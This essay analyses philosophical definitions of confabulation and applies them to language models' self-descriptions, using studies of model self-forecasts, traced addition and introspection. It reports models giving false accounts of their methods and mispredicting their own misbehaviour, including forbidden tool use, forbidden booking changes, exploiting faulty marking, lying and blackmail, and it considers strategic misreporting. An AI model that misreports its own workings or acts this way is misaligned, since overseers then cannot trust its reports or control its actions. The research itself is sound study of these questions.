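The third and fourth conditions correspond to the two faults in Hirstein's two-factor theory. The first fault, in perception, memory or the sense of one's own body, produces an ill-grounded claim. The second affects the executive processes that check and correct thoughts, and leaves the claim uncorrected. Someone with only the first fault would notice the problem and look for help. People who go blind, for example, normally say so. People with Anton's syndrome are at least partly blind, usually because of damage at the back of the brain, but they insist that they can see. Hirstein attributes their insistence to further damage at the front.

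The theory also offers an explanation of Capgras syndrome, in which a patient believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. Seeing their father, for example, no longer gives the patient the usual feeling of familiarity, and the patient explains the strangeness by supposing that the man is someone else. Frontal damage then prevents the patient from realising how implausible this is.

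Many patients confabulate about only one subject. A woman may deny that her arm is paralysed and still talk accurately about her family. Hirstein suggests that the brain may have several checking processes, each for certain kinds of information, so that one can fail while the others keep working.

Hirstein's "should" in the fifth condition means that a person whose executive processes were working properly would not make the claim. It does not imply blame. Murray and Finocchiaro, in *These Confabulations Are Guaranteed to Improve Your Marriage!*, quote his comparison with a car, which should move down the road if it is working as well as it can. The sixth condition reflects the calm certainty of many patients and excludes someone who offers a hesitant guess.

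### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

In *Confabulation and delusion*, Coltheart and Turner consider cases where a person is asked something they do not know or have no access to, often why they did or believed something. They define the person's answer as a confabulation if the person gives it instead of saying "I don't know" and does not intend to deceive the questioner.

This definition has no separate condition for belief or confidence, although Coltheart and Turner think that confabulators typically believe what they say. According to Bortolotti, they argue that the shoppers in the stocking study did not realise they lacked the answer and accepted their own explanations as true. A quiz contestant who has no idea when a bridge opened and says "1932?" meets every condition of the definition, since the contestant is not trying to deceive anyone. Hirstein's definition excludes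 the contestant, who does not believe the answer, is not confident about it, and knows that it is a guess.

The definition is also narrower than Hirstein's in that it requires a question. It therefore excludes the patient who, without being asked anything, kept trying to leave the hospital for home every evening.

Hirstein and colleagues used a similar idea to measure confabulation in two split-brain patients. The experimenter held up an object either where only the patient's right hemisphere could see it or behind the patient's head, and asked for its name. The score was the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and "don't know" answers together:

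wrong / (wrong + don't know)

Someone who gave three wrong answers and said "I don't know" once would score 0.75, however many objects they named correctly. Both patients were about twice as likely to confabulate when the right hemisphere could see the object. Hirstein suggests that the right hemisphere may have passed on a feeling of confidence without the information to justify it.

A high score could also mean that the patients were guessing because the experimenters seemed to want an answer. The researchers therefore asked them to rate their confidence from one to five after each response, and found that confidence was significantly lower when neither hemisphere had seen the object. The confidence-signal explanation is tentative because the study had only two patients. But the need for the ratings points to a weakness in Coltheart and Turner's definition, which would count both an honest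 guess and a confident invention as confabulation.

### Bortolotti's four shoppers

Bortolotti's account of everyday confabulation covers the explanations people offer for their own attitudes and choices. To confabulate, a person must be ignorant of some of the key causes of the attitude or choice and must make an ill-grounded claim about those causes. In making the claim, the person often, but not always, commits to other beliefs that do not fit the facts. The person must also be sincere, since Bortolotti regards knowingly reporting something untrue or ill-grounded as lying.

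Bortolotti illustrates the account with imaginary shoppers. Three of them choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings, and each says that pair was the brightest.

Sylvia chooses the pair of stockings on the right because she mistakenly believes it is the brightest. She is right about why she chose it, so she is not confabulating. Roberto chooses the same pair because of its position, but he doesn't realise this. He confabulates when he says he chose it for its brightness, and he also comes to believe, falsely, that it is brighter than the others.

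Swati's choice also results from position, but she takes the question "Why did you choose this pair?" as a request to justify her choice. Brightness might be a good reason for preferring one pair of stockings to another, but it can't justify a choice between identical pairs. Bortolotti considers this an epistemic failure too, but strictly, Swati does not meet the second necessary condition, because she makes no claim about what caused her choice.

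Freya picks the nightgown on the right because of its position, but says she chose it because it was softer than the others. It is softer, so she does not acquire a false belief about the nightgowns. She still confabulates, because its softness did not lead her to choose it.

Sylvia, Roberto and Swati could all say the same words. A listener could tell them apart only by knowing what caused each choice and how each shopper understood the question. Bortolotti accepts that some people in the real study may have been like Sylvia or Swati, but assumes that most were like Roberto. Even Sylvia may not fully understand her choice. If the position of the stockings made them look brighter to her, she knows why she chose them but not why she believed they were brighter.

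People can be ignorant of the causes of their choices in different ways. Roberto may never have heard of position effects. Bortolotti also imagines a company director who hires Tim over Arya, an equally good candidate, because of an unconscious bias. The director might learn about such biases at a workshop and still refuse to accept that one influenced her decision, because she thinks of herself as fair. Other people hear the true explanation and dismiss it as absurd.

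Moral judgments may provide examples of this last kind. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about a brother and sister who had sex once, used two forms of contraception, and remained close afterwards. Most people said it was wrong, and some gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as the risk of a baby. Haidt attributes the judgment to a socially conditioned feeling of disgust. Someone who heard this explanation might insist that they were applying a moral principle. They might be right, since a person can sincerely believe that incest is wrong whatever its consequences. Bortolotti acknowledges this objection and points to other experiments, in which a bad smell or a dirty desk made people's moral judgments harsher without their realising it.

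In all these cases, people know what they chose or judged and are wrong only about why. Bortolotti therefore argues that everyday confabulation need not undermine people's knowledge of their own attitudes. Choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they did not make, is harder to reconcile with this view, and Bortolotti does not analyse it in depth.

### Objections to the conditions

Bernecker argues that Hirstein's fourth condition is too weak, because a person can believe that a thought is ill-grounded without knowing it. Suppose a patient believes that his account of yesterday is ill-grounded only because a horoscope told him to distrust it. He is right by luck, so he does not know that the account is ill-grounded, and he meets the condition. Bernecker proposes that a confabulator must not believe, or at least not justifiably believe, that the thought is ill-grounded. Only the first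 version excludes this patient, because a horoscope does not justify his belief. The problem rarely matters in practice, since the sixth condition requires confidence, and few people remain confident of a story they think is baseless.

The fifth condition is more controversial. Bernecker objects that people can't be required to know something they have no way of finding out. The stocking shoppers could not discover by reflection that position had influenced them, so it is wrong to say they should have known their explanations were ill-grounded. Bortolotti and Cox use the same principle to criticize Hirstein.

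Bernecker's other example is an experiment that Bortolotti and Cox also discuss. A hypnotist suggested to participants that one of their arms belonged to someone else, and told them to forget the suggestion. The researchers then asked them to pick up objects from a tray next to that arm. Participants who used their unaffected arm explained this with remarks such as "my other arm is stuck". When the researchers asked what they would say if a doctor found that the arm was normal and their own, some replied that the doctor would be wrong. They could not remember the suggestion, so they could not know where their belief came from.

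Hirstein's car comparison answers part of this objection. A car with a broken engine can't move, but it still makes sense to say that it should. In the same way, a patient with frontal damage should know that his story is ill-grounded, even though the damage prevents it. The comparison does not answer the objection for the shoppers, whose brains may have been working as well as anyone's. If healthy people can't detect position effects, a shopper who fails to detect one has not malfunctioned.

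Bernecker considers amending the definition to say that the person should know "under normal conditions" that the thought is ill-grounded. But healthy people overlook many of their own biases under normal conditions. If "normal" also excluded those situations, it would only mean "when not confabulating", and the definition would be circular.

The Brains Blog's *Confabulatory explanations* draws a more useful distinction between what the shoppers could not have known and what they should have noticed. They had no introspective access to the true cause of their choice, so their ignorance of it was faultless. But the items were identical, and they should have noticed that the chosen one was not softer or brighter. This supports the fifth condition in Roberto's case, since he could have looked at the stockings again, but not in Freya's, since looking again would only have confirmed that her nightgown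 was softer. Freya therefore confabulates on Bortolotti's account but probably not on Hirstein's, unless one thinks she should have known that people often misjudge their own reasons.

Bernecker's most serious objection concerns the third condition, and it applies to every epistemic theory of memory confabulation. Suppose Jill learns that John F. Kennedy was assassinated in 1963. Later, her friends show her plausible but misleading evidence that it happened in 1964. Jill still remembers the correct year, but she can't rule out 1964, so her belief is no longer justified. Bernecker argues that because genuine memories can be unjustified, a lack of justification can't be what distinguishes confabulation from memory.

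Michaelian offers a reply that Hirstein could use. Jill's memory initially gave her some justification, which her friends' evidence later overrode. An epistemic theorist can say that a confabulation lacks even this initial justification. The reply works for Jill because her friends' joke did not affect the process that preserved the date.

Bernecker also argues that confabulations can be justified. On one theory, a belief is justified if it coheres with the person's other beliefs, as many confabulations do. By this standard, inventing the adoptions made Henry better justified in what he said about his marriage. This result is a stronger objection to the coherence standard than to the third condition. Hirstein instead requires that beliefs be formed reliably, and Bernecker agrees that confabulations are very unlikely to meet that standard.

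Bortolotti and Cox raise the opposite problem, that existing epistemic definitions do not give sufficient conditions for confabulation. Suppose a gambler watches a roulette ball land on black ten times and confidently announces that red is due. He believes this on bad grounds, and he does not realise they are bad, although he should. He meets all six of Hirstein's conditions, but most people would call him superstitious rather than say he was confabulating.

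The Brains Blog's *Epistemic definitions of delusion and confabulation* (2013) argues that epistemic faults can't separate clinical conditions from ordinary irrationality, because superstitions, racist attitudes and flattering beliefs about oneself are also often implausible, badly supported and hard to change. According to the post, epistemic definitions are still useful for diagnosis, but something more must explain what makes the clinical cases different.

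Bortolotti's account covers only claims about the causes of the speaker's own attitudes or choices, so it excludes the gambler's prediction. It also excludes Henry's claim about the length of his marriage. Bortolotti can accept this because the account is meant for everyday explanations, but a general definition has to include Henry's claim.

### Do patients and healthy people do the same thing?

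Even if the conditions fit both groups, patients and healthy people may meet them for unrelated reasons. Levy, in *Brain Fiction*, a review of Hirstein's 2005 book of that name, argues that the two-factor theory, which posits one fault in producing a claim and another in checking it, has "a stage too many". A man who has been in hospital for six months may tell a false but plausible story about yesterday, and the process that produced it need not have been faulty. Healthy brains may also produce wild ideas all the time and discard them, in which case only the checking has failed in people who voice them.

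Levy goes further and suggests that some confabulators may have neither fault. A split-brain patient may explain his actions in the normal way, from whatever information he has, but the operation has cut him off from the information he needs. Levy thinks the cases are too varied for one explanation. Some people who deny an obvious disability are otherwise rational. Levy doubts that a local failure of checking could account for this, because a blind woman who says her sight is fine ought to notice the conflict whenever she walks into a chair.

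Hirstein proposes that when healthy people confabulate, their checking processes work, but something directs them away from the claim. Langdon (2009), in *Confabulation and delusion*, doubts that any single checking mechanism, damaged or misdirected, could unite all these cases.

Turner and Coltheart (2010), in *Confabulation and delusion*, point out that confabulations and delusions have much in common even when they begin with different faults. People often hold them with conviction, keep them despite contrary evidence, act on them and seem unconcerned. Turner and Coltheart think the same failure of monitoring may underlie both. These similarities are a reason to look for a shared mechanism, but similar behaviour can have different causes.

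Coltheart later took another approach in *Confabulation and conversation*, which attributes a patient's abnormal experiences to brain damage but treats confabulation as something healthy people do too. Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, reports that Coltheart traces all confabulation to a human drive for causal understanding. That would unite the clinical and everyday cases, but it would share the second fault in Hirstein's theory. Stammers (2018), in *Confabulation, Explanation, and the Pursuit of Resonant Meaning*, notes that others reject Coltheart's explanation for clinical cases because they think these patients are telling stories with a social role rather than looking for causes.

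Murray and Finocchiaro warn against concluding that "confabulation" is only a loose label for several different things. They think that conclusion would blur the line between confabulation and other irrational beliefs, and make it harder to diagnose and help people. These are reasons to want a unified account, but they do not show that one is true.

An epistemic definition could work even if confabulation has no single mechanism. Doctors define anaemia by a low level of haemoglobin, although bleeding and a shortage of vitamin B12 cause it in different ways. Most of Hirstein's conditions are similarly neutral about causes. The fifth is an exception, because saying what the person should have known requires knowing what a properly working checking process would do.

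### Delusion, self-deception, rationalisation and ordinary error

In *Delusion and confabulation*, Langdon and Turner describe the usual contrast between delusions, which are false beliefs associated with psychiatric illness, and confabulations, which are false memories associated with neurological disorder. They point out that the two overlap, since both involve accepting a distorted version of reality. A patient with Capgras syndrome who believes that an impostor has replaced his father has a delusion, even if he never mentions it. If someone asks why anyone would impersonate his father and he answers, "Perhaps my father paid him to take care of me," that answer is a confabulation.

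This follows Hirstein's view, as Bernecker reports it, that delusions are beliefs and confabulations are claims. Bernecker adds that delusions always resist counter-evidence and typically conflict with the person's other beliefs, while confabulations need not do either. But some confabulations also resist counter-evidence, so resistance alone does not show which of the two an individual case is. Henry, who was confabulating, kept saying he had been married for four months even after his interviewer cited the record.

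Hirstein illustrates self-deception with an imagined doctor who has symptoms that he would recognise as terminal cancer in a patient. The doctor explains each one away as a minor ailment and refuses to consider them together. He believes that he is healthy, but he feels some conflict because part of his mind still represents the evidence against it. A confabulating patient has lost that conflicting information and feels no conflict. Hirstein's test is to ask, "Are you sure?" In an experiment, the split-brain patients immediately answered "yep" or "positive". Hirstein expects a self-deceived person to hesitate or become defensive, but this expectation does not come from an experiment. If the doctor had told an insurer that he was healthy while fully aware of the cancer, he would have been lying.

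People rationalise mainly to justify themselves, whereas they engage in everyday confabulation mainly to explain themselves. Jefferson illustrates the difference with someone who walks past a beggar in icy rain and then sees a friend stop to give him money. Embarrassed, the person thinks that the beggar would only have spent the money on drugs. If the person admits that they gave nothing because of the cold and the trouble of finding a wallet, but adds that this was right anyway because the beggar would have bought drugs, they are rationalising without confabulating. If they sincerely but falsely say that they gave nothing because the beggar would have bought drugs, they are doing both. Swati resembles the first version, since she offers a justification without saying that it caused her choice.

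A driver who parked on level two but remembers level three is a test case for ordinary error. People's memory for where they parked an hour ago is usually good enough to rely on, so the driver's claim has reasonable grounds and does not meet Hirstein's third condition. But if the driver uses the same car park every day, regularly mixes up the levels, and still insists on level three, the grounds are poor and the driver should know it. No sharp boundary separates the two situations, and The Brains Blog draws the same conclusion about memory distortions in general.

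### What a language model's self-description would have to satisfy

None of the three definitions requires the self-description to be false. The table lists what each does require.

| Condition | Hirstein | Coltheart and Turner | Bortolotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model makes a claim about itself | The model answers a question about itself | The model makes a claim about what caused its attitude or choice |
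| Grounds | The claim is ill-grounded | The model does not know the answer or has no access to it | The model is ignorant of key causes, and the claim is ill-grounded |
| Belief | The model believes the claim | No separate condition | The model sincerely takes the claim to be true |
| Intent | Covered by the belief condition | The model does not intend to deceive | Covered by sincerity |
| Awareness of the fault | The model does not know that the claim is ill-grounded | No separate condition | The model does not know that the claim is ill-grounded |
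| Standard | The model should know that the claim is ill-grounded | None | None |
| Confidence | The model is confident of the claim | None | No separate condition |

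## Whether models' self-descriptions are ill-grounded

Hirstein and Bortolotti both say that a confabulator makes an ill-grounded claim. When the claim is about the speaker, "ill-grounded" can mean at least three things:

1. No supporting evidence: the speaker has no information that supports the claim.
2. No causal link: the state or event that the claim describes played no part in producing the claim.
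3. An unreliable process: whatever produced the claim does not usually produce true ones.

Someone who says she had toast for breakfast normally has all three kinds of ground. She can see the crumbs on her plate, she has a memory caused by eating the toast, and people are usually right about what they ate an hour ago. Philosophers emphasize different grounds, with Hirstein focusing on reliability and Bernecker on a causal link.

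A language model's self-description can have one kind of ground without the others. Suppose a chatbot says that it makes more mistakes in graduate physics than in primary-school arithmetic. Its training text probably contained evidence that chatbots do, and the claim is true of nearly all of them. But the chatbot would say the same if it were an exception, so its own mistakes have no causal link to the claim. The reverse may also happen. Blandfort and Pawar compared models' forecasts with their behaviour and found that some models' forecasts of how easily they would give way to pushback were systematically reversed, with higher forecasts where they gave way less. Such forecasts may well depend on something inside the model, but they will mislead anyone who believes them.

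### Reports of strain during an impossible task

One way to look for a causal link is to change the wording around a model while keeping its situation the same. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) did this with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each model had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission, each time with a new objection. With every action, the model also described its state in a few words and rated its discomfort from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). One available tool had no effect but was described as clearing whatever had built up inside the system and returning it to a neutral state.

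After a model used this tool, its discomfort rating fell by 1.17 points on average, although no model completed the task. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 called itself "frustrated" and rated its discomfort 5 before using the tool, then called itself "cautiously optimistic" and gave a 3 afterwards. A second tool, with a neutral description, lowered the ratings less in all four models and not at all in Opus, though for GPT-5.1 the difference between the two tools was small enough to be chance. This comparison suggests that the ratings did not fall only because the models used the first tool when their discomfort was at a peak and about to fall anyway.

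Szeider offers two explanations. The models may have written what suited a story about relief while nothing relevant changed inside them. Or the description may have changed their processing, which then changed the ratings, much as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain. On the second explanation, an internal state did affect the ratings, but they are still a poor guide to how the task is going.

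The models also had some evidence of relief, because a tool description told them that their state would be reset and they had little reason to doubt it. In further runs, Szeider removed this evidence by telling the models that such language was cosmetic and that their ratings should reflect only whether submissions succeeded. Opus then never used the tool and GPT-5.1 seldom did. Gemini and Grok kept using it, and their ratings still fell by more than a point on average, even though they had made no progress on the task and could no longer trust the description.

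### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Nobody knows how a language model should rate its own discomfort. A model's account of how it did a sum is easier to check, provided someone can see how the model did it. Researchers at Anthropic came close to seeing this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They identified features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable ideas such as "ends in 9", and traced which features led to which others.

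Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a total near 92. The other path deals only with last digits. One of its features responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, like an entry in a memorised addition table, and promotes answers that end in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

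When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. They repeated the trace within this longer conversation and found the same two paths that produced the answer.

Haiku's account is partly right, since the model does use the fact that 6 and 9 add to a number ending in 5. But the researchers found no carried 1, and the tens digit comes from the rough estimate. The same table entry also helped Haiku complete the year in a journal citation. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which supports their interpretation of what the entry does.

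This is good evidence that the account is false, but it has limits. Anthropic says that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it reveals may be an artefact of the tools. The model could be carrying in the part the method misses, though work on other models makes this less likely. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix. It proposes that they add by manipulating these helices in a way that resembles moving the hand of a clock, which isn't carrying either. Small networks trained only on addition have learned to carry, however, so Haiku's explanation would have been true of them.

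The account could be false and still have a causal link to the addition. The researchers traced how Haiku produced the answer 95, but not how it produced the words about carrying. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but learned to do sums without relying on those explanations. If they are right, Haiku would have given the same explanation however it had done the addition. A direct test would be to alter one of the two paths and see whether the explanation changed.

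Haiku's training text is evidence that people add by carrying, but there is no sign that Haiku had any information about its own method. Whether the process that produces its explanations is reliable depends on which sums one counts. If a user asks for the working in columns before the answer, "I carried the 1" will usually be true, because the model has written out the carrying. For sums that the model answers in one word, the claim is probably false nearly every time.

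Models' accounts of their methods are sometimes well grounded. When the researchers gave Haiku a problem that required the square root of 0.64, its written solution used the square root of 64, and they found that step in the trace. Another problem required the cosine of a large number, which the model cannot work out directly. Haiku said it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation. When they supplied a hint about the answer, Haiku worked backwards from the hint, choosing steps that would lead to that answer. All three written solutions could look equally sound to a reader.

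### What decided a choice

Few self-descriptions can be traced like this, but researchers can often infer from a model's choices which factors influence them. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. In one set of problems, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other in at least one respect, so there was no obvious answer. Other sets concerned public policies and software. The researchers tested four models or pairs of closely related models, each with and without extended reasoning.

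From 400 problems in each set, they estimated how much weight a model gave to each attribute:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + *w*₃*d*₃ + *w*₄*d*₄

Here *p* is the probability that the model chooses option A, and *b* is any general leaning towards A. Each *d* is A's advantage over B on one attribute, from −2 to 2, and each *w* is that attribute's weight. Suppose safety has a weight of 1.5 and efficacy 1. If A is one level better on both, safety contributes 1.5 in A's favour and efficacy 1, so safety counts as the deciding attribute unless another attribute contributes more.

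On 100 new problems per set, the formula predicted 80.4% of the choices. But the attribute the model named as decisive matched the formula's only 61.0% of the time. The match rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software without extended reasoning to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policies with it. Naming attributes at random would give a match about a quarter of the time, or more often if the model named only attributes on which its chosen option was better. The models were selective about what they named, since they almost never called the thickness of the label's border decisive when the researchers substituted it for durability.

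Some of the mismatches are near ties. The model and the formula disagreed 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes contributed almost equally, compared with 11% in the quarter with the clearest winner. Freedman and Toni also removed one attribute at a time in 314 cases of disagreement. Removing the attribute that the formula picked changed the model's choice in 59.2% of them, compared with 36.0% for the attribute that the model had named. So the models often named an attribute that did influence them but left out one that influenced them more.

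It is less clear why the models named the attributes they did. In a second test, the researchers opened a fresh conversation and asked the model to score how decisive each attribute was, without making a choice. The top-scoring attribute matched the formula 61.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the attribute the model named when choosing. Having just made the choice therefore seems to have given the model no advantage. It may have named attributes from a general view of what matters in a drug, or it may have weighed the attributes the same way both times. One way to separate these explanations would be to ask a second model to name the attribute behind the first one's choice.

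Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, describe a case where a model's explanation was plausible but wrong. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 how many hours a mother and daughter would need for a 360-piece jigsaw, and told it to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. In all five attempts, Opus ignored this instruction and gave the correct answer, 1. When they asked which part of the prompt had most affected its answer, it picked the instruction it had ignored. Removing that instruction changed none of its answers, while removing the request for an answer in hours changed all five, mostly to 60. An instruction to give a smaller number seems more likely to matter than a unit of time, just as a stocking's quality seems more likely to matter than its position on a table.

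### Forecasts and the behaviour they describe

Seven of Blandfort and Pawar's nine evaluations measured demographic bias in decisions such as loans, giving way to pushback, accuracy on exam questions, exploiting a faulty marking scheme, using forbidden tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and extreme acts such as blackmail. The other two put the model in charge of an airline's customer service and counted how often it made forbidden changes to bookings and how often it passed the customer to a human.

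They divided each evaluation into conditions, such as the academic subjects in the pushback evaluation, and calculated the correlation between the forecast rates and the measured rates. A model scores well if it forecasts higher rates for the subjects where it gives in to pushback more often, even if all its forecasts are too low. A model that gives the same forecast for every subject scores zero. The figures below are averages of these correlations across models and evaluations.

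| Basis of the forecast | Information supplied | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | A description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | A description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself | Its measured behaviour in other conditions | +0.19 |
| A different model, Claude Sonnet 4, asked about the model | The same measurements | +0.28 |
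| The model, asked about itself | The exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | +0.28 |
| Other models, each asked about itself | The exact test questions | +0.35 |
| The average behaviour of other models | No forecast needed | +0.53 |

The gap between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error, and it made little difference which model had made a forecast. When a model was shown the exact questions, its answers correlated with its own behaviour at +0.27 and with other models' behaviour at +0.25.

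These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would be no distinctive behaviour for a model to predict. On exam accuracy, models nearly do behave alike. Only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to one model, since the same subjects are hard for all of them. In the airline tasks the share was about 97%, yet the models' forecasts from a description correlated with their behaviour at only +0.01 for forbidden changes and +0.08 for handing over to a human.

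Given a description of an evaluation, models forecast a rate of harmful behaviour for themselves that was 15 percentage points lower than their forecast for a generic agent. The gap was 9 points when they could see the exact questions. On the evaluation with forbidden tools, their forecasts were on average 42 points below the actual rate. On exam accuracy, where a higher rate is better, the models forecast higher rates for themselves than for a generic agent, so they did not have a general habit of giving low numbers.

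A model might know its habits but misreport them. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. They gave six models lists of behaviours and asked only how many the model would show, so it never had to report a particular one. The forecasts recovered this way were no better than chance, though Blandfort and Pawar accept that their tests can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting. Newer and larger models did not clearly do better. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the forecasts of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were only 0.02 better than those of smaller models, well within the margin of error.

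Zeng and colleagues' benchmark counts a self-description as successful if it matches what the model does, regardless of what produces the match, so it tests only reliability. Across its nine tasks, a model may have to say whether a change to a prompt would change its answer, how likely it is to answer correctly, or how often its replies would contain a certain feature. The prompts come from mathematics, coding, safety and social bias.

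A model whose answers rarely change could do well on the first of these tasks by always saying no. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that ignores the individual example:

skill = the model's score − the simple rule's score

If a model's answers change in 5% of examples, the simple rule of always saying no scores 0.95, and a model that follows it has a skill of 0. The best of the 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of +0.147. Zeng and colleagues contrast this with a ceiling of +1, but a model can reach +1 only where the simple rule scores 0. In the 5% example, a model with perfect self-knowledge would have a skill of 0.05. The models are therefore closer to the best possible result than they appear when compared with +1.

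Models still mispredict their own answers in easy cases. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school mathematics problem whose answer is 623. Zeng and colleagues then showed them a version with a short misleading statement added and asked whether the statement would change their answer. Both answered no. When given the altered problem to solve, GPT-5.5 gave 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten.

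### The dispute over privileged access

A model has privileged access if it knows something about itself that an outsider with the same information could not work out. Binder and colleagues argued in 2024 that some models have it. In their experiment, as summarised in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025), they trained models to answer questions about their own replies, such as what the second character of their reply to a certain prompt would be. The models then predicted their own replies better than other models trained on the same facts could.

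Song and colleagues raise two objections. The models showed strong signs of self-knowledge only after special training, so the result may not apply to ordinary models. The models also differed from one another. If model B was trained on different text from model A, it may predict A badly because of that difference. A could then predict itself better than B does, even without any access to its own workings. A fairer comparison would use a near-copy of A in place of B.

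Song and colleagues therefore compared 21 openly available models, including several that were the same except for the random numbers used to start their training. They used pairs of sentences that differ only slightly, one grammatical and one not. A model's underlying preference is the difference between the log probabilities it gives them:

ΔDirect = log *P*(S₁) − log *P*(S₂)

They also asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it preferred one answer, which they called ΔMeta. If models have privileged access, a model's ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect better than it matches a near-copy's ΔDirect.

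Similar models predicted each other better than dissimilar ones did, but a model had no further advantage in predicting itself. Even within a single model, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25. Misunderstanding the questions can't fully explain this, because the models did well on the grammar under both methods. A second experiment asked which of two words better continued a text. The result was the same, even when the text was a random string of words, where no right answer could lead the models to the same choice.

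The finding covers only grammar and word choice in open models without special training, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better. Binder and colleagues could also be right about what training can achieve. Blandfort and Pawar gave four models training of that kind, with 30,000 examples. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in predicting features of its next reply rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, compared with 43.2% for always giving the most common answer. But the correlation between its behaviour and its forecasts of how it would behave across many situations rose only from +0.18 to +0.19.

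Their tentative explanation is that these are different kinds of fact. When a model reads a prompt, the computation that would produce its reply is already under way, and training only has to connect the prediction to it. A fact such as "gives way on 30% of law questions" is a pattern across many computations, and no single one contains it. If this is right, there may be no internal state that could be causally linked to a forecast of a rate. People can partly avoid this problem because they remember some of what they have done. A chatbot with no record of its earlier conversations cannot, unless someone supplies one.

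Blandfort and Pawar also trained models directly on records of their own behaviour. Every model improved at forecasting the tendency it had trained on, a measure of how readily it agrees, but the training also changed that tendency. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-72B's forecasts matched its behaviour before the training (a correlation of +0.95) more closely than its new behaviour (+0.85). The improvement did not carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

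Zeng and colleagues rewarded models for accurate self-descriptions, which raised the average skill of all three they trained. When trained models predicted each other, a Qwen model sometimes predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model did. In another pairing, between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the models had an advantage in predicting themselves. Together with experiments in which researchers plant a concept in a model's activations, these results are consistent with models having some access to what is happening in them at the moment or what they are about to say. They give little support to the idea that models have special knowledge of how they tend to behave.

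### Does a sound general theory count as grounds?

The main objection to calling models' self-descriptions ill-grounded is that a model can base them on a general theory of AI assistants, since its training text contains a great deal about how assistants behave. Similarly, a newly qualified surgeon who has not yet seen herself at work may expect to be slow in her first month because she knows how new surgeons usually do, and nobody would call her forecast ill-grounded. The objection shows at least that many of models' self-descriptions have some evidence behind them.

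Some models visibly reason in this way. Zeng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 how often its solution to a coding problem would call one of Python's common built-in functions. It put the probability at 92%, explaining that max() was "the idiomatic and most common choice" for such a problem. Only one of its five solutions called such a function, and in the other four Opus wrote out the comparison itself. It had considered that alternative and judged it rare, as it may be among programmers in general.

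How well this defence works depends on how accurate the theory is. Blandfort and Pawar's results show that an accurate theory is possible, since the average behaviour of other models predicted a model's own at +0.53. The models' stated views of AI agents in general, given from a description, predicted it much less well, at +0.16. When the models were asked about themselves, the figure dropped to +0.04, so they didn't make full use even of the theory they had. A new surgeon who expects new surgeons to be slow, but herself to be quick, can't justify that expectation by what she knows about new surgeons. Zeng and colleagues note that people's predictions of how they would behave in hypothetical situations are also systematically biased.

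The defence is too broad for explanations of past choices, because it would count some confabulations as well grounded. Nisbett and Wilson thought that their shoppers relied on the common-sense theory that people choose stockings for their quality, which is a decent general theory. But if a sound general theory were enough, Bortolotti's confabulating shopper Freya would have good grounds for saying that she chose her nightgown for its softness. Her theory supports the claim that shoppers often choose for softness, but it gives weaker support to the claim that softness decided her choice, especially between nearly identical nightgowns.

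Forecasts and explanations also lead listeners to assume different things. Everyone forecasts partly from general knowledge, and listeners expect this. But when a person explains how they did a sum by saying "I carried the 1", listeners assume they noticed themselves doing it. If they only inferred it from how people usually add, they should have said "presumably".

General theories also produce claims that are right by luck. In the evaluation that included blackmail, Blandfort and Pawar showed models the complete scenarios, and the models almost always forecast that they would misbehave 0% of the time. This was correct for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, which never misbehaved in 20 attempts at each of the 24 conditions. The other models did misbehave in some conditions. Since models usually gave this forecast whether or not it was true, its truth does little to explain why GPT-5.5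 gave it.

"Luck" may be slightly unfair, because developers may have trained GPT-5.5 both to avoid blackmail and to say that it would avoid it, which would give the behaviour and the forecast a common cause. But a model can evidently predict that it would avoid blackmail and then commit it, so a listener learns little from the forecast alone. The models may also have recognised the scenarios as tests, in which case even the true forecasts might not hold elsewhere.

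### Verdict on false accounts of method

How ill-grounded a false account of method is depends on what it describes. Haiku's claim to have used a calculator is the clearest case, because there was no calculator use to cause the claim and the model had no evidence for it. The claim to have carried the 1 is nearly as ill-grounded. Evidence about how people add does not support a claim about how a language model adds, and for sums done without written working the claim is almost certainly unreliable. The addition probably didn't cause the claim either, although no one has traced the explanation to check.

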